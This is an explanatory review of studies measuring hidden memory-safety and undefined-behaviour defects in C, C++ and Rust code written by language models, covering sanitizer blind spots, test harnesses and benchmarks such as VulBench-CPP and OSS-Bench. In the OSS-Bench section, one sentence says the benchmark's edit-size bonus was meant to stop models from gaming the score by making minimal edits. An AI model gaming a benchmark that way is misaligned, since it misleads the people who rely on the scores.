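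One demonstration program checks a password and contains a one-byte heap overflow, an uninitialised read and a leak. At `-O0`, Clang's sanitizers detect the overflow and the uninitialised read, then detect the leak once the other two bugs are fixed. At `-O1` they detect none of the three. At `-O2` the compiler removes the password check because of the undefined behaviour, so the program accepts any password, and the sanitizers still report nothing.

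Researchers differ on whether an error that the compiler removes counts as a miss. Li and Su do not blame the sanitizer, because the compiled program no longer makes the error. Isemann and colleagues call the bug hidden, because a different compiler or optimisation level can bring it back. The second view seems right for judging generated code, because the evaluator is assessing source code that somebody else will compile with other settings.

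The practical damage is harder to gauge. Isemann and colleagues searched open-source projects for bugs hidden in this way and found 19. Ten were leaks, and only one was a buffer overflow.

Adding UBSan to an ASan build recovers some reports lost to optimisation, because UBSan's checks prevent some optimisations. For example, ASan alone misses a loop that clears 65 bytes of a 64-byte buffer at `-O2`, but a build with both sanitizers detects it. Adding UBSan to an MSan build can instead hide bugs. In one example, it stopped MSan from reporting a simple uninitialised read, even without optimisation.

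### When the test script drops the report

A sanitizer may detect an error that the test harness, the script that runs the tests, doesn't record. UBSan by default lets the program continue after an error, so a harness that checks only standard output and the exit code can record a pass after a signed overflow. The same harness records a failure after an ASan report. Its results would then include memory errors but omit signed overflows, and whoever runs it might conclude that models rarely produce signed overflows.

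Treating every non-zero exit code as a sanitizer report produces false positives, because programs also exit that way after ordinary failures. Isemann and colleagues searched the error output for sanitizer messages instead. This doesn't work for builds with `-fsanitize-trap`, which print no message. It is safer to compile with `-fno-sanitize-recover=all` and check both the exit code and the error output.

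### Testing the sanitizers themselves

Sanitizers have bugs too. Users notice false alarms and report them, but they rarely notice when a sanitizer misses an error. Li and Su found only 29 reports about sanitizer correctness in the GCC and LLVM bug trackers over five years, and about two-thirds of them concerned false alarms.

The tool UBfuzz starts with a random valid C program and inserts a statement that causes one chosen error, such as setting an index just past the end of an array. It then compiles the program with different compilers and optimisation levels. If one build reports the error and another does not, a debugger checks whether the build that reported nothing still executes the faulty line. If it does, the optimiser did not remove the error, so the sanitizer is probably at fault.

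Over five months, UBfuzz generated about 130 million programs and led to 31 reports of sanitizer bugs. Developers confirmed 20 as new bugs, rejected one and had fixed six when the paper appeared. In 29 of the 31 cases the sanitizer had missed an error, and in the other two it gave wrong details. One program read index 2 of a two-element array, which is one past the end. GCC's ASan caught this at `-O0` but missed it at `-O2`, where it didn't add a check to that access. The bugs affected every optimisation level, so compiling at `-O0` doesn't avoid them all.

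Vintila, Zieris and Horsch (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Memory Safety Sanitizers*, measured sanitizers' design limits as well as bugs. Their tool, MSET, combines error types, memory regions and access types into 232 small C programs, each with one memory error. They compared 16 sanitizers and also ran the programs without any. The table gives the share of test programs in which the error did not take effect.

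| Type of error | No sanitizer | ASan |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous overflow or underflow | 40% | 77.7% |
| Access through a cast to a larger type | 40% | 60% |
| Jump straight to another object or field | 25% | 25% |
| Use of memory after its lifetime | 0% | 50% |
| Double free | 0% | 100% |
| `free` on an address `malloc` never returned | 0% | 100% |

ASan's average detection rate is 54.25% for the three spatial types and 83.3% for the three temporal types. Without a sanitizer, the spatial average is 35%, partly because Linux leaves unmapped memory between the heap, the stack and global variables, so ASan adds about 19 percentage points. It adds nothing for direct jumps, and it misses every use of freed memory that the program has since reallocated.

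MSET gives each combination equal weight, however rare it is in practice, so these percentages don't measure the chance of catching a typical bug. Its jumping programs also calculate exactly where their target lies, whereas a stray index in real code might hit a redzone. But the test programs are very simple, and Vintila and colleagues expect a sanitizer that fails one to fail on more complicated code too.

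Sanitizers that attach bounds to each pointer did better on spatial errors. EffectiveSan's detection rate averaged 94.1%. It caught every direct jump, including those between fields, but only 6.25% of uses of an object after its lifetime had ended. Vintila and colleagues describe its implementation as a prototype.

### Which reports should count

All these gaps lower the measured defect rate. Sanitizers could plausibly also raise it by flagging harmless behaviour.

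Memory leaks do no harm in a contest solution, because the operating system reclaims all of a program's memory when it exits. In a server, they can eventually exhaust memory. Leak counts are also unreliable, because Isemann and colleagues found that both GCC and Clang often optimise the leaking allocation away. The counts partly reflect coding style too, because a `std::vector` frees its memory automatically, while a C array from `malloc` does not. For short programs, it makes sense to leave leaks out of the defect rate.

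A signed overflow with no visible effect is still a defect in the source code, though often a minor one, because an overflow that is harmless in one build can lead the compiler to remove a safety check in the next. *Undefined Behavior in C and C++* (2026), an experiment with UBSan on desktop software, mentions harmless undefined behaviour as a kind of false positive. For example, a hash function that overflows a signed integer may give the intended result on every machine its author will ever use. GCC and Clang have an option, `-fwrapv`, that makes signed overflow wrap around, but a program that depends on this option is correct only when compiled with it.

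Which kinds of error a study counts can change its headline figure more than which model it tests. In an invented example, 1,000 programs pass all their tests. Of these, 20 have a memory-safety error, 30 others have only a different kind of undefined behaviour, and 100 more have only a leak.

| What counts as a defect | Programs | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety errors | 20 | 2% |
| All undefined behaviour | 50 | 5% |
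| Any sanitizer report, including leaks | 150 | 15% |

Publishing the counts by type lets readers apply their own definition, but a program that stops at its first error is counted only under that error. *ASanity* calls this bug shadowing. For example, if a program stops at the first UBSan report, an integer overflow can hide a later out-of-bounds write, so the count of memory-safety errors is too low.

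## Self-contained programs written by models and by people

Programming contest problems make it easy to compare model-written code with human code, because each problem has a precise statement, ready-made test inputs and many existing human solutions, and each solution fits in one file. Mahmud and colleagues used such problems to build VulBench-CPP, a benchmark of 8,918 C++ programs. Their main result is that sanitizers report errors far more often in model-written programs than in human ones. In their data on programs that pass all tests, however, sanitizers report errors more often in the human programs.

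### How the comparison works

The 851 problems come from CodeContests, a public dataset released in 2022 with DeepMind's AlphaCode system. Mahmud and colleagues gave each problem to three models with published weights: Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. The prompt contained no worked examples or security advice. Each model answered each problem three times, for a total of 7,659 replies. Some replies, most often Gemma's, contained no usable code, which left 7,223 programs.

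For comparison, the benchmark includes up to two human solutions per problem, 1,695 in all. They were written before AI coding assistants were widely available, though some of the programmers may have used one.

The programs, compiled with g++ 13.3.0, ran on the problems' public tests under ASan and UBSan. These sanitizers do not detect uninitialised reads, and the published error categories do not include leaks.

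### Results for all programs

Of the model-written programs that compiled, 9.3% triggered a sanitizer report, compared with 2.6% of the human-written ones. Both figures underestimate how much of the code is defective, partly because 291 of the problems had no public tests to run. Among programs that ran at least one test, both rates are about two-thirds higher, and the ratio between them is still 3.6.

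| Author | Programs with a report | Share of compiled programs | Share of programs that ran a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 173 | 8.6% of 2,018 | 14.3% of 1,206 |
| LLaMA | 217 | 9.6% of 2,272 | 15.7% of 1,382 |
| Qwen | 224 | 9.8% of 2,290 | 16.2% of 1,379 |
| All three models | 614 | 9.3% of 6,580 | 15.5% of 3,967 |
| People | 43 | 2.6% of 1,665 | 4.3% of 995 |

The rates hardly changed when the models wrote the programs again. Over three rounds, the share of compiled programs with a report ranged from 8.2% to 8.9% for Gemma, 8.5% to 10.3% for LLaMA and 9.5% to 10.0% for Qwen, compared with 2.2% and 3.0% for the two sets of human solutions. Random variation in the models' answers therefore does not explain the gap. But every round used the same problems and tests, so a bias in either would affect every round.

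Mahmud and colleagues also fitted a regression, because up to nine model-written programs answer the same problem and because the models failed more tests. The regression gives an odds ratio, where the odds of a report are the number of programs with one divided by the number without. Among programs that ran a test, the odds are 614/3,353 for the models and 43/952 for people, an unadjusted odds ratio of about 4.1. Adjusting for the shared problems and each program's test pass rate lowers the ratio to 2.15 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03).

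As a check, they repeated the regression 200 times, each time with only two randomly chosen model-written programs per problem. The median odds ratio was 2.55, and the difference was statistically significant every time. The difference did not appear with other tools. Static analysis flagged the two groups about equally often, and a bounded model checker flagged human code slightly more often.

### Which errors the sanitizers reported

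More than half of the reports on the models' programs were for signed integer overflow. The table gives the number of programs with each error per 100 that compiled.

| Error | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Signed integer overflow (CWE-190) | 5.05 | 0.66 |
| Heap buffer overflow (CWE-122) | 2.39 | 0.24 |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | 0.59 | 0.00 |
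| Division by zero (CWE-369) | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Stack buffer overflow (CWE-121) | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| `free` on a pointer into the middle of a block (CWE-761) | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The gap depends heavily on which defects are counted. For signed overflow alone, the models' rate is nearly eight times the human rate. For spatial and temporal memory errors combined, the rates are about 3.5 per 100 for the models and 1.5 for people, a ratio of 2.3. That ratio may be too high, because the listed categories account for at most 36 of the 43 human programs with a report. If the other seven all had memory errors, the ratio would be 1.8.

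Overflow is common in contest code because many problems have answers that do not fit in 32 bits. Mahmud and colleagues give an example from Gemma. The task is to subtract the smallest prime divisor of a number from it, again and again, and count the steps until it reaches zero. Abridged, the program does this:

```cpp
long long n;
cin >> n;
int count = 0;
while (n != 0) {
    long long d = smallest_prime_divisor(n);
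    n -= d;
    count++;
}
cout << count << endl;
```

Gemma used a 64-bit type for `n` but a 32-bit one for the counter. UBSan reported an overflow on three of the problem's eight tests. If `n` is 10 billion, the right answer is 5 billion, because an even number stays even after each subtraction of 2. On hardware where overflow wraps around, the counter ends at 705,032,704, so the program either exceeds the time limit or prints the wrong answer.

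An ordinary functional test would reject that program without any help from a sanitizer. The defect is real, but it is not hidden.

### Programs that had passed every test

Separating the programs by test result shows how often this happened. The counts of failing programs follow by subtraction from Mahmud and colleagues' totals.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ran at least one test | 3,967 | 995 |
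| Passed every test | 764 | 748 |
| Passed every test, with a sanitizer report | 14 | 27 |
| **Defect rate among passing programs** | **1.8%** | **3.6%** |
| Failed at least one test | 3,203 | 247 |
| Failed at least one test, with a sanitizer report | 600 | 16 |
| Defect rate among failing programs | 18.7% | 6.5% |

Of the 614 model-written programs with a sanitizer report, 14 (2.3%) had passed all their tests, compared with 27 of the 43 human-written programs with a report (63%). Discarding every program that failed a test would have removed 98% of the model-written programs with detected defects, but only 37% of the human-written ones.

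So the 3.6-fold gap describes these models' code before anyone tests it. It matters to a person who pastes in code without running it, or to a system that executes whatever a model writes. For a person who accepts only passing code, the measured risk was about one program in 55, lower than for the human solutions. Mahmud and colleagues are still right that passing the tests does not imply security.

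The regression does not overturn this. Its single odds ratio of 2.15 averages over programs of every pass rate, but the ratios in the table point in opposite directions, at about 3.3 among programs that failed a test and 0.5 among those that passed them all. The combined figure supports the claim that the models' programs are worse overall, but it is little evidence about the ones a tester would keep.

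### How much weight the reversal can bear

These numbers are not enough to conclude that models write safer passing code than people do. With only 14 events for the models and 27 for people, the 95% intervals overlap, running from about 1.1% to 3.1% for the models and from 2.5% to 5.2% for people. The real uncertainty is larger, because these intervals treat every program as independent, although several passing programs often solve the same problem.

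Selection bias is a bigger problem. Only 19% of the models' programs passed every test, compared with 75% of those written by people. The models' passing programs presumably solve mostly easier problems, where the code is short and has fewer arrays to overrun, while the human ones include solutions to many harder problems. A fairer test would compare defect rates only on problems that both a model and a person had solved.

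The tests are also weak. Mahmud and colleagues did not separate problems with large or stressful inputs from the rest, and they expect richer test suites to produce more reports. The true rates are therefore likely to be well above 1.8% and 3.6%.

Better tests could change both how many programs pass and how many of those trigger sanitizer reports, because both depend on the same inputs. A large input could make an apparently correct program fail, removing it from the passing group. It could also expose an out-of-bounds access in a program that still prints the right answer. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger, or whether the answer would be the same for programs written by models and by people.

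The pass rate is a problem in the regression too, because a bug can itself lower the pass rate. Gemma's counter caused the sanitizer report and very likely the failed test as well. Comparing programs with equal pass rates removes part of the difference that such bugs create, so the adjusted odds ratio of 2.15 probably understates how much more often these models write defective code. The unadjusted rates are a better measure of this, at least for these tests.

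CodeContests is public, so the models may have seen the problems, or even the human solutions, during training. A model that reproduces an accepted solution will pass the tests and copy any hidden bugs in it. This would move the defect rate of the models' passing programs towards the human rate, without showing how the models handle new problems. Mahmud and colleagues do not attribute any of the gap to such exposure, but they cannot rule it out.

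### GPT-4o and the importance of the inputs

An older experiment tested passing code on harsher inputs. In *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful*, Chong, Yao and Neamtiu (2024) compared C code written by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, with human code from popular GitHub repositories. They used 202 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, 15 data structures and algorithms, and three cryptographic algorithms.

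LeetCode compiles each submission with ASan and treats a sanitizer report as a failure. It accepted 177 of GPT-4o's 202 solutions, or 87.6%, and rejected 12 for runtime errors. Seven of those were accesses outside a buffer, array or object, four were signed overflows, and one was a request for more memory than ASan permits. The overflow reports suggest that the site's build also includes UBSan checks. The Clang static analyzer had missed eight of the 12 errors.

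LeetCode's test includes the sanitizers, so no accepted program can have triggered a sanitizer report on LeetCode's inputs. If all 12 programs had printed the right answers in an ordinary build without sanitizers, 12 of 189 passing programs, or 6.3%, would have been defective. This is an upper limit, and the real figure was probably lower because some of the 12 would surely have crashed or printed wrong answers. There is no matching human figure because the human solutions had passed LeetCode's checks before they entered the repository.

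Chong and colleagues wrote unit tests by hand for the data structures and algorithms, including edge cases such as removing an item from an empty queue. All 15 of GPT-4o's programs passed. The researchers then ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, which varied the values passed to each operation. Twelve of the 15 programs (80%) crashed. Nine of the 12 human-written programs that they could fuzz (75%) also crashed.

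These rates are more than 20 times those in VulBench-CPP, for both people and models. Contest tests stay within the problem's stated limits, while AFL supplied values that a sensible caller might never use. Many of the crashes would therefore matter only if the code received untrusted input. The choice of inputs affected the results far more than whether a person or a model had written the code.

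Chong and colleagues' table does not support their conclusion that GPT-4o's code is more prone to crashes than human code. They counted 451 unique crashes for GPT-4o and 364 for the human code, but three human programs were too broken to fuzz and contributed no crashes, while GPT-4o's versions of the same three contributed 117. Without those three tasks, GPT-4o's total falls to 334, below the human total. Among the remaining tasks, the human code had more crashes on six, GPT-4o's had more on three, and neither crashed on the other three. GPT-4o's code did hang more often on these tasks, 11 times against 6.

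The crash counts are noisy because AFL counts a crash as unique if the program reached it by a new path, so one bug can account for dozens of unique crashes. Chong and colleagues report that GPT-4o's AVL tree, a self-balancing search tree, was an exact copy of the human version, yet the two versions had crash counts of 58 and 64. The copying also shows that training exposure is a real concern.

GPT-4o's graph program was also a copy, but it left out the safety checks. The human function for creating a graph stops if the number of vertices is negative or if `malloc` fails to allocate memory. GPT-4o's function checks neither. If the number is −1, converting it to an unsigned size produces an enormous request, `malloc` most likely returns a null pointer, and a later access through that pointer crashes the program. AFL still recorded more crashes in the human version than in GPT-4o's, 40 against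 25, possibly because it counts the abort signal from a failed `assert` as a crash.

Missing checks on allocation sizes also explain why Clang's static analyzer reported more issues in the paper's GPT-4o code (128) than in its human-written code (116). Warnings about unchecked sizes passed to `malloc` made up 81 of the issues in GPT-4o's code and 61 of those in the human code. Without those warnings, the human code had more issues, 55 against 47.

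### How a model gets a buffer size wrong

A smaller experiment by Chong and colleagues shows how one such bug can arise. They gave GPT-4o a program that stores the alphabet without the letter G, counts its length and allocates a buffer of that many bytes. A separate function sets the buffer to zero in a loop, and GPT-4o had to fill in the number of repetitions, which should be 25. It was right in 41.6% of 1,000 attempts. In the example they print, it wrote 26, the length of the full alphabet.

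GPT-4o was right 92.8% of the time with the full alphabet and 99.3% with a plain constant, but only 31.2% when the program contained a constant size along with an irrelevant calculation of a string's length. Chong and colleagues infer that the model relied on the familiar pattern of the alphabet instead of the actual string. Its answers fit that explanation but cannot prove it on their own.

Writing 26 bytes into a 25-byte block is the same mistake as in `copy_name`. On 64-bit Linux, the extra byte again lands in harmless padding unless the program runs under ASan.

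### Newer models and other languages

*The Reliability Gap* (Jarrin, Antonie and Chaturvedi, 2026) examined 1,195 C programs written by GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. The tasks became harder in stages, from pointers to dynamic memory to data structures. Most of the code compiled, but runtime checks frequently found "definitely lost" heap memory, and some programs hung.

"Definitely lost" is Valgrind Memcheck's term for leaked blocks. A hang is serious, but any test with a time limit will reveal it. Neither finding is much evidence of whether programs that appear to work access memory out of bounds or use freed memory.

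Jarrin and colleagues also found a lower density of static-analysis errors in code from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Only two of the four models have this design, so the difference could easily come from their training or size.

C and C++ tests seem more likely to miss signed overflow than any other defect, and a comparison with Rust gives some idea of the scale. Rust's debug builds stop the program when an integer calculation overflows, much as a UBSan build can. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) studied failing programs that seven models wrote for 1,651 contest-style problems in four languages. They used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the failures by cause, and its labels matched human labels for 81% to 91% of runtime errors, depending on the language.

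| Language | Runtime failures | Due to numeric overflow | Due to out-of-bounds access |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2,955 | 145 (4.9%) | 1,510 (51.1%) |
| C++ | 1,616 | 62 (3.8%) | 970 (60.0%) |
| Rust | 5,700 | 2,508 (44.0%) | 1,603 (28.1%) |

The same models on the same problems produced 40 times as many overflow failures in Rust as in C++. Nogueira and colleagues infer that many overflows in C and C++ go unnoticed, which is surely part of the explanation. But Rust programs index arrays with unsigned integers, so subtracting 1 from an index of 0 stops the program. In C++, the same subtraction often gives a harmless −1, or wraps around in a way the standard defines. The Rust count is therefore too high as an estimate of undefined behaviour in the C++ versions. It also doesn't measure how many of those versions printed the right answer.

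The newest of the seven models, GPT-oss 120B, failed much less often than the others. Nogueira and colleagues break down the runtime failures by model for Java, where GPT-oss 120B had 132, GPT-4.1-mini had 345 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had 924. None of GPT-oss 120B's 132 failures were overflows. These results are encouraging, but they cover only visible failures, in a language that prevents most memory errors.

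None of the four studies includes the leading proprietary models of 2026, and there seem to be no published sanitizer results for these models on contest problems. The VulBench-CPP figures should not be used as estimates for them. A stronger model will pass more tests, so its passing programs will include solutions to harder problems, and their defect rate could be higher than 1.8% even if the model's code is better throughout. It will also produce fewer failing programs, so a larger share of its remaining defects would be in code that passes, as is already the case for the human contestants.

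## Functions rewritten by models inside PHP and SQLite

In an old C project, models usually change working functions rather than write new programs. In *OSS-Bench*, Jiang, Yap and Liang (2025) had language models rewrite thousands of functions in two such projects, the PHP interpreter and the SQLite database engine. When the PHP project's own tests ran on the rewritten code, sanitizers reported fairly few errors for the best models, but fuzzing then exposed hundreds.

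### The rewriting task

Jiang and colleagues extracted the functions from the source code and dropped the shortest and longest, about 10% of the total, leaving 10,534 functions in PHP and 7,321 in SQLite. They tested 17 models on PHP and nine of those on SQLite. They prompted each model to optimise the function, ensure memory safety, improve efficiency and reply with code only. They asked for efficiency to force real changes, because a model that returned every function unchanged would never break anything.

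The model saw only the function itself. It could not look up the callers or compile its answer, which makes memory safety harder to ensure than it sounds, because a C function often depends on rules that other functions keep. In this invented example, a model has added a bounds check:

```c
char *field(struct record *r, int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= r->count) return NULL;   /* added */
    return r->fields[i];
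}
```

The check can break a working caller, even though it looks like an improvement. Suppose the code that builds a record always stores an empty string after the last field, and one caller reads that string when an optional field is missing. The original function returned the empty string, but the new one returns a null pointer, and the caller crashes when it dereferences that pointer. The code compiles, and every test that includes the optional field still passes.

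In the sample answer on the OSS-Bench website, the model similarly adds a check that makes a PHP function return null if its argument is null. If the function's callers don't test for a null result, the check only moves the crash somewhere else.

Some additions didn't compile. In one PHP function, several of the strongest models inserted error handling common elsewhere in PHP but passed one argument too many. In a simple text-encoding function that needed no optimisation, only Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B produced code that compiled, because it added nothing. Jiang and colleagues attribute these mistakes to memorised PHP code. Two hand-picked cases are weak evidence for that, and the prompt required improvements whether or not a function needed any.

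### How the scoring works

Jiang and colleagues calculated the compilation score by inserting one rewritten function at a time into the project, rebuilding it and taking the share of builds that succeeded. They left out functions that had no effect on the build.

The test score is the average share of the project's tests passed over 1,000 runs for each model. Each run replaced about 1% of the functions at once (100 for PHP, 73 for SQLite), drawn at random from those that had compiled, so a typical function took part in about ten runs.

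The sanitizer score starts at 100 and drops by a fixed amount for each distinct sanitizer alert in the logs of these builds and test runs. Memory leaks incur half that deduction. The paper names ASan only as an example and does not list the compiler flags. Its fuzzing results include integer overflows, so UBSan was probably also enabled.

A model whose builds never started would trigger no alerts and earn a perfect sanitizer score. OSS-Bench therefore chains the three raw scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, so that a poor early result drags down the later ones:

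c₁ = s₁

c₂ = s₂ × c₁ ÷ 100

c₃ = s₃ × c₂ ÷ 100

The final score is the average of c₁, c₂ and c₃, plus 0.1 points for each line the model changed per function, on average. OpenAI's GPT-o1 had raw scores of 93.45, 86.81 and 89.65 on PHP. Its chained scores, c₁ to c₃, are 93.45, 81.12 and 72.73, which average 82.43. It changed about 25 lines per function, which adds 2.52 points and gives a final score of 85.0.

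This final score measures memory safety poorly. GPT-o1's sanitizer alerts together lowered its score by only 2.8 points, and the bonus for changing many lines offset most of that. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first on PHP with 85.3, but without the bonus it would have scored slightly below GPT-o1.

### How many alerts the tests produced

The number of alerts is more informative, and the deductions make it possible to work it out. On PHP each alert costs 0.69 points, so:

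number of alerts = (100 − sanitizer score) ÷ 0.69

Nearly all the results are whole or half numbers, as expected if a leak counts as half an alert. The table lists eight of the 17 models.

| PHP interpreter | Functions that compiled | Average share of tests passed | Sanitizer score | Implied alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 100% | 99.4% | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-o1 | 93.5% | 86.8% | 89.65 | 15 |
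| o3-mini | 92.7% | 89.8% | 84.48 | 22.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.0% | 89.6% | 84.13 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 92.9% | 82.7% | 68.95 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.3% | 76.1% | 59.29 | 59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.9% | 62.2% | 47.56 | 76 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 83.5% | 68.8% | 38.25 | 89.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.3% | 63.3% | 30.66 | 100.5 |

The real number of alerts is higher if some were leaks. GPT-o1's 15 could be 15 memory errors, or ten memory errors and ten leaks. Each model wrote only one version of each function, and counts this small vary by chance, so the difference between 15 and 23 means little, though the difference between 15 and 45 is probably real.

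The bottom three models in the table are the ones Mahmud and colleagues used for VulBench-CPP, their benchmark of contest programs. On PHP, these models' code triggered five to seven times as many alerts as GPT-o1's. This is another reason not to apply the VulBench-CPP rates to stronger models, which were already available in early 2025.

Model size was a bad predictor of the number of alerts. On PHP, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had about 64, fewer than the older Qwen 2.5 Coder, which has four times as many parameters.

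The rewritten functions triggered far more alerts in SQLite than in PHP. Each SQLite alert deducts 0.19 points, so o3-mini's score of 72.16 implies about 147 alerts, compared with 22.5 on PHP. Qwen3-30B-A3B had about 232, compared with 45. Jiang and colleagues do not explain the difference, but SQLite's tests may reach more of the rewritten code.

The deductions seem to be set so that the worst model in each project scores almost exactly zero. If so, the sanitizer score only ranks the compared models against each other, and the same score on PHP and SQLite can mean very different numbers of errors.

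### What fuzzing added

Jiang and colleagues also fuzzed the PHP builds. They took the first 500 valid sets of replaced functions from each of two models, GPT-o1 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and ran 50,000 generated inputs on every build. They fuzzed the original PHP code for comparison. The table counts distinct bugs.

| Type of bug | Original PHP | With GPT-o1's edits | With Qwen3-30B-A3B's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
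| Segmentation fault | 3 | 101 | 211 |
| Spatial memory error | 37 | 64 | 164 |
| Temporal memory error | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Other undefined behaviour | 15 | 163 | 350 |
| **Total** | **56** | **336** | **736** |

A segmentation fault occurs when a program accesses an address that the operating system does not let it use, often through a null pointer. It crashes a build without sanitizers too. The last category covers errors such as integer overflow.

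Jiang and colleagues write that the models' edits introduced "roughly ten times more" violations, but that figure is roughly the average of two quite different results and fits neither model well. GPT-o1's total is 6 times the original and Qwen3's is 13 times. Excluding the 56 bugs that were already there, GPT-o1's edits added about 280 and Qwen3's about 680, or 5 and 12 times the original number.

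The size of the increase also depends on the type of error. Spatial and temporal errors together rose from 38 to 72 with GPT-o1's edits and to 175 with Qwen3's. Segmentation faults rose from 3 to 101 with GPT-o1's edits and to 211 with Qwen3's. Most of the added bugs, 88% for GPT-o1 and 80% for Qwen3, were segmentation faults or other undefined behaviour. Spatial and temporal errors matter most to attackers, but a null pointer crash can still take a server down.

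Qwen3 introduced more than twice as many bugs as GPT-o1, although it changed less than half as many lines (about 11 per function, against 25). Per changed line, it introduced more than five times as many bugs. OSS-Bench's bonus for larger edits was meant to stop models from gaming the score by making small edits, but here the model that made smaller edits did worse on safety anyway.

### Why the project's tests found so few

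For GPT-o1, fuzzing found about 19 times as many added bugs as the tests had found alerts, and for Qwen3 15 times as many, from half the number of builds. This is partly because the fuzzer ran 25 million inputs for each model, while the test suite runs the same fixed cases each time, but the kind of input probably mattered more than the number.

PHP's developers mostly write each test to check one feature, using values that suit that feature. The fuzzer FlowFusion joins these tests by connecting their data flows, so that code from one test works on a value from another (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Fuzzing the PHP Interpreter via Dataflow Fusion*). In 24 hours, it covered 24% more lines of PHP's code than two leading fuzzers, AFL++ and Polyglot, and PHP's developers have since added it to their official tools.

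The conference slides for *Fuzzing the PHP Interpreter via Dataflow Fusion* describe a 20-year-old PHP bug that FlowFusion exposed by combining two ordinary tests, neither of which could trigger it alone. One test loops over an array of strings and encodes each of them. The other loads a one-line XML document and fetches a list of nodes from it. When FlowFusion made the loop run over the list of nodes instead of the array, ASan reported a use of freed memory.

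Rewritten functions are exposed to the same problem. The added bounds check in the earlier example fails only when one part of the program builds a record without the optional field and another part then reads it. According to NUS Computing's *Fusing the Flows*, an article from the university where the tool originated, the most stubborn bugs occur in untested interactions like this one. A model given only one function at a time is unlikely to account for them.

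The tests ranked the two models correctly. Qwen3 had three times as many alerts as GPT-o1 under the tests and 2.4 times as many added bugs under fuzzing. Jiang and colleagues say that testing, which needs fewer resources than fuzzing, is good enough to tell models apart, and this result supports them, though only for one pair of models. In their own scores, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each had about half as many alerts as Qwen3, which contradicts their statement that GPT-o1 and Qwen3-30B-A3B produce the fewest new bugs and that all other models produce substantially more.

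### Why these counts don't give a defect rate

OSS-Bench cannot be used to measure the defect rate among passing programs, because it tests 100 rewritten functions at a time. An alert could come from any one of the 100, or from two of them together. Batching also makes the failure rate higher for builds than for individual functions. If 1% of rewrites broke a test, about 63% of builds would contain at least one such rewrite.

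About 9,800 of GPT-o1's functions compiled, so if each of its 280 added bugs came from a different function, very roughly 3% of those functions would be defective. The same calculation gives 7% for Qwen3. These estimates could be too high, because one bad function can cause errors in many places and be counted as several bugs. They could also be too low, because each rewritten function was in only about five of the 500 builds. The fuzzer therefore had about 250,000 inputs with which to expose a bug in that function, compared with 25 million for a bug in the original code.

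It is also unclear how many of the fuzzed builds had passed PHP's tests. Jiang and colleagues don't define a "valid" set of replacements, but they probably mean one that allowed the test suite to start. The average test pass rate fell from 99.4% to 86.8% with GPT-o1's edits, so at least some builds were visibly broken, and no maintainer would have released them. Jiang and colleagues report that many bugs appeared after the test suite had passed, which is the most important result for hidden defects, but they don't give a number.

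The experiment compared the models' replacements with PHP functions that have had years of bug reports, reviews and fuzzing, while the replacements had none. A programmer who rewrote 10,000 working functions, each in isolation and without compiling anything, would surely add bugs too. Because no human group did the same task, the results cannot show that models are worse at it than people. No maintainer had requested these edits, and a project that accepted them wholesale would take a risk for little benefit. The experiment is better evidence about unnecessary rewrites than about requested fixes or new features.

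The models date from early 2025 or before, and several generations have followed. The latest known revision of Jiang and colleagues' paper is dated 20 May 2025, and the project's website still carried a "Beta" label in January 2026. A search found no repeats with newer models. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) covers newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it tests them as agents on tasks that span several files, so its results cannot update the PHP and SQLite figures.

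## Code completed at the site of a known vulnerability

Some researchers change one function at a time, at a place where a programmer once made a memory error. They take a bug that OSS-Fuzz found, delete the code that the developers changed to fix it, and have a model fill the gap. They then run the project's own tests and the stored input that used to crash the program. A completion that passes the tests but still crashes has a hidden defect, so the researchers can directly measure the defect rate among passing programs. Jiang and colleagues could not do this with OSS-Bench because it replaced about a hundred functions at a time, and they could not tell how many of those were defective.

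For strong models from 2025, that rate is around 30%, compared with 1.8% for the contest programs. Much of the difference probably comes from how researchers choose the tasks.

Asare and colleagues used a similar, earlier design to test GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They gave it the C and C++ code around known vulnerabilities and inspected its suggestions for the original bug or the later fix. Inspection doesn't require a working build, but it's hard to tell this way whether code that resembles neither is vulnerable.

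### Where the crash inputs come from

The ARVO dataset supplies the bugs, the crash inputs and the builds. Mei and colleagues built it from OSS-Fuzz reports of crashes that look relevant to security, happen on every run, and no longer happen in a later version. They rebuild the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code and keep a case only if the input crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one.

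Most of the work in reproducing old bugs is rebuilding the software, because a project from 2018 rarely compiles against the libraries of 2026. ARVO therefore restores every dependency to the version in use at the time. On 100 randomly chosen reports, it reproduced 81 bugs, while OSS-Fuzz's own tool reproduced 37. Of the 24 reports on projects with five or more components, ARVO reproduced 21 and OSS-Fuzz's tool none, so a benchmark built with OSS-Fuzz's tool would contain mostly simple projects.

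ARVO also has to find the commit that fixed each bug. OSS-Fuzz typically checks once a day whether a crash has gone away, which leaves a range of possible changes. For one bug in the image program ImageMagick, the range covered 14 commits and 83 files. ARVO narrows the range by repeatedly building a version near its middle and running the crash input on it. For a heap overflow in the image library libheif, OSS-Fuzz had identified an edit to a README file as the fix. ARVO found that the actual fix was a commit made nearly two years later, which corrected the size in a call to `memcpy`.

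Mei and colleagues checked samples by hand and estimate that 89.4% of the fixes ARVO identifies are correct. Most of the incorrect ones stop the crash without removing the bug, for instance by changing the build settings.

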